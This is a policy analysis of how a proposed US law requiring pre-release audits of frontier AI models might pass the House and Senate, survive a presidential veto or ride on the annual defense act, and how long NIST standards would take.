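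Public opinion matters more when people care enough about an issue to vote on it. Gun owners who opposed the 2013 bill cared that much, but many of its supporters did not. AI safety differs in that no large group of voters is attached to unaudited models. The organized opposition would come mostly from companies and their donors, who are few but have a lot of money. Another serious incident would probably move senators more than a few extra points in a poll.

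### Agreement with the House

A bill needs only a simple majority in the House, where leaders tightly control the schedule. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, would have to decide whether to bring up Cantwell's bill, the FRONTIER Act or something else. He has strong reason to listen to Trahan because she already has a detailed bill, a Republican partner in Jay Obernolte and a revised plan that would keep stricter state laws in force.

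Both chambers must pass identical text. If the House passed a version of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate passed Cantwell's bill, negotiators would have to settle the central disagreement, which is whether a developer needs approval to release a model. The July text of the House bill requires no approval. One possible compromise would require the audit only for the largest developers, or only for models that had shown a dangerous ability. Without a text of her own, Cantwell would be negotiating over amendments to someone else's bill, so she has good reason to publish one early.

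Democrats also have a quarrel with the Commerce Department, which would get the new powers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes a November 23 statement in which Jeffries promised to investigate Nvidia and alleged "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department. Democrats who believe the allegation may not want to let Lutnick decide which AI models can go on sale. They could still support Cantwell's plan if the bill gave NIST's scientists more independence or put enforcement outside the department.

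### The president's decision

If both chambers passed the bill, President Trump would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he did neither while Congress was in session, it would become law without his signature.

The president prefers self-regulation and would probably veto anything close to the October framework. But the accord he signed in September leaves room for later legislation. A bill that made the accord's outside audits a legal duty would be much harder for him to reject than one presented as a replacement for the accord. He would probably also want the bill to override state AI laws.

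Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need 11 Republicans to vote against their own president. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term. He had vetoed that bill, the annual defense act, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.

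Cantwell's best option may also be to add her proposal to the defense act. Congress passes one every year, and a president can't veto her proposal without also holding up military policy. Rounds's seat on the Armed Services Committee could help her include testing for cyber and weapons risks. But the leaders of both parties usually have to accept such additions, and opponents of a mandatory audit could keep it out, as opponents of preempting state AI laws did with preemption in the 2025 act.

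A law that funds CAISI, requires incident reports and makes some testing compulsory therefore looks much more likely to pass before 2029 than one that requires the full audit before release. Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" for the Democrats before the presidential election, which could tempt them to campaign on a vetoed bill instead of accepting a weak one. If NIST again needs two years to write its standards, a law passed at the end of 2027 would produce them around the end of 2029, almost a year into the next president's term. If Congress waited for that president to sign the law, the standards would be ready in 2031 at the earliest.
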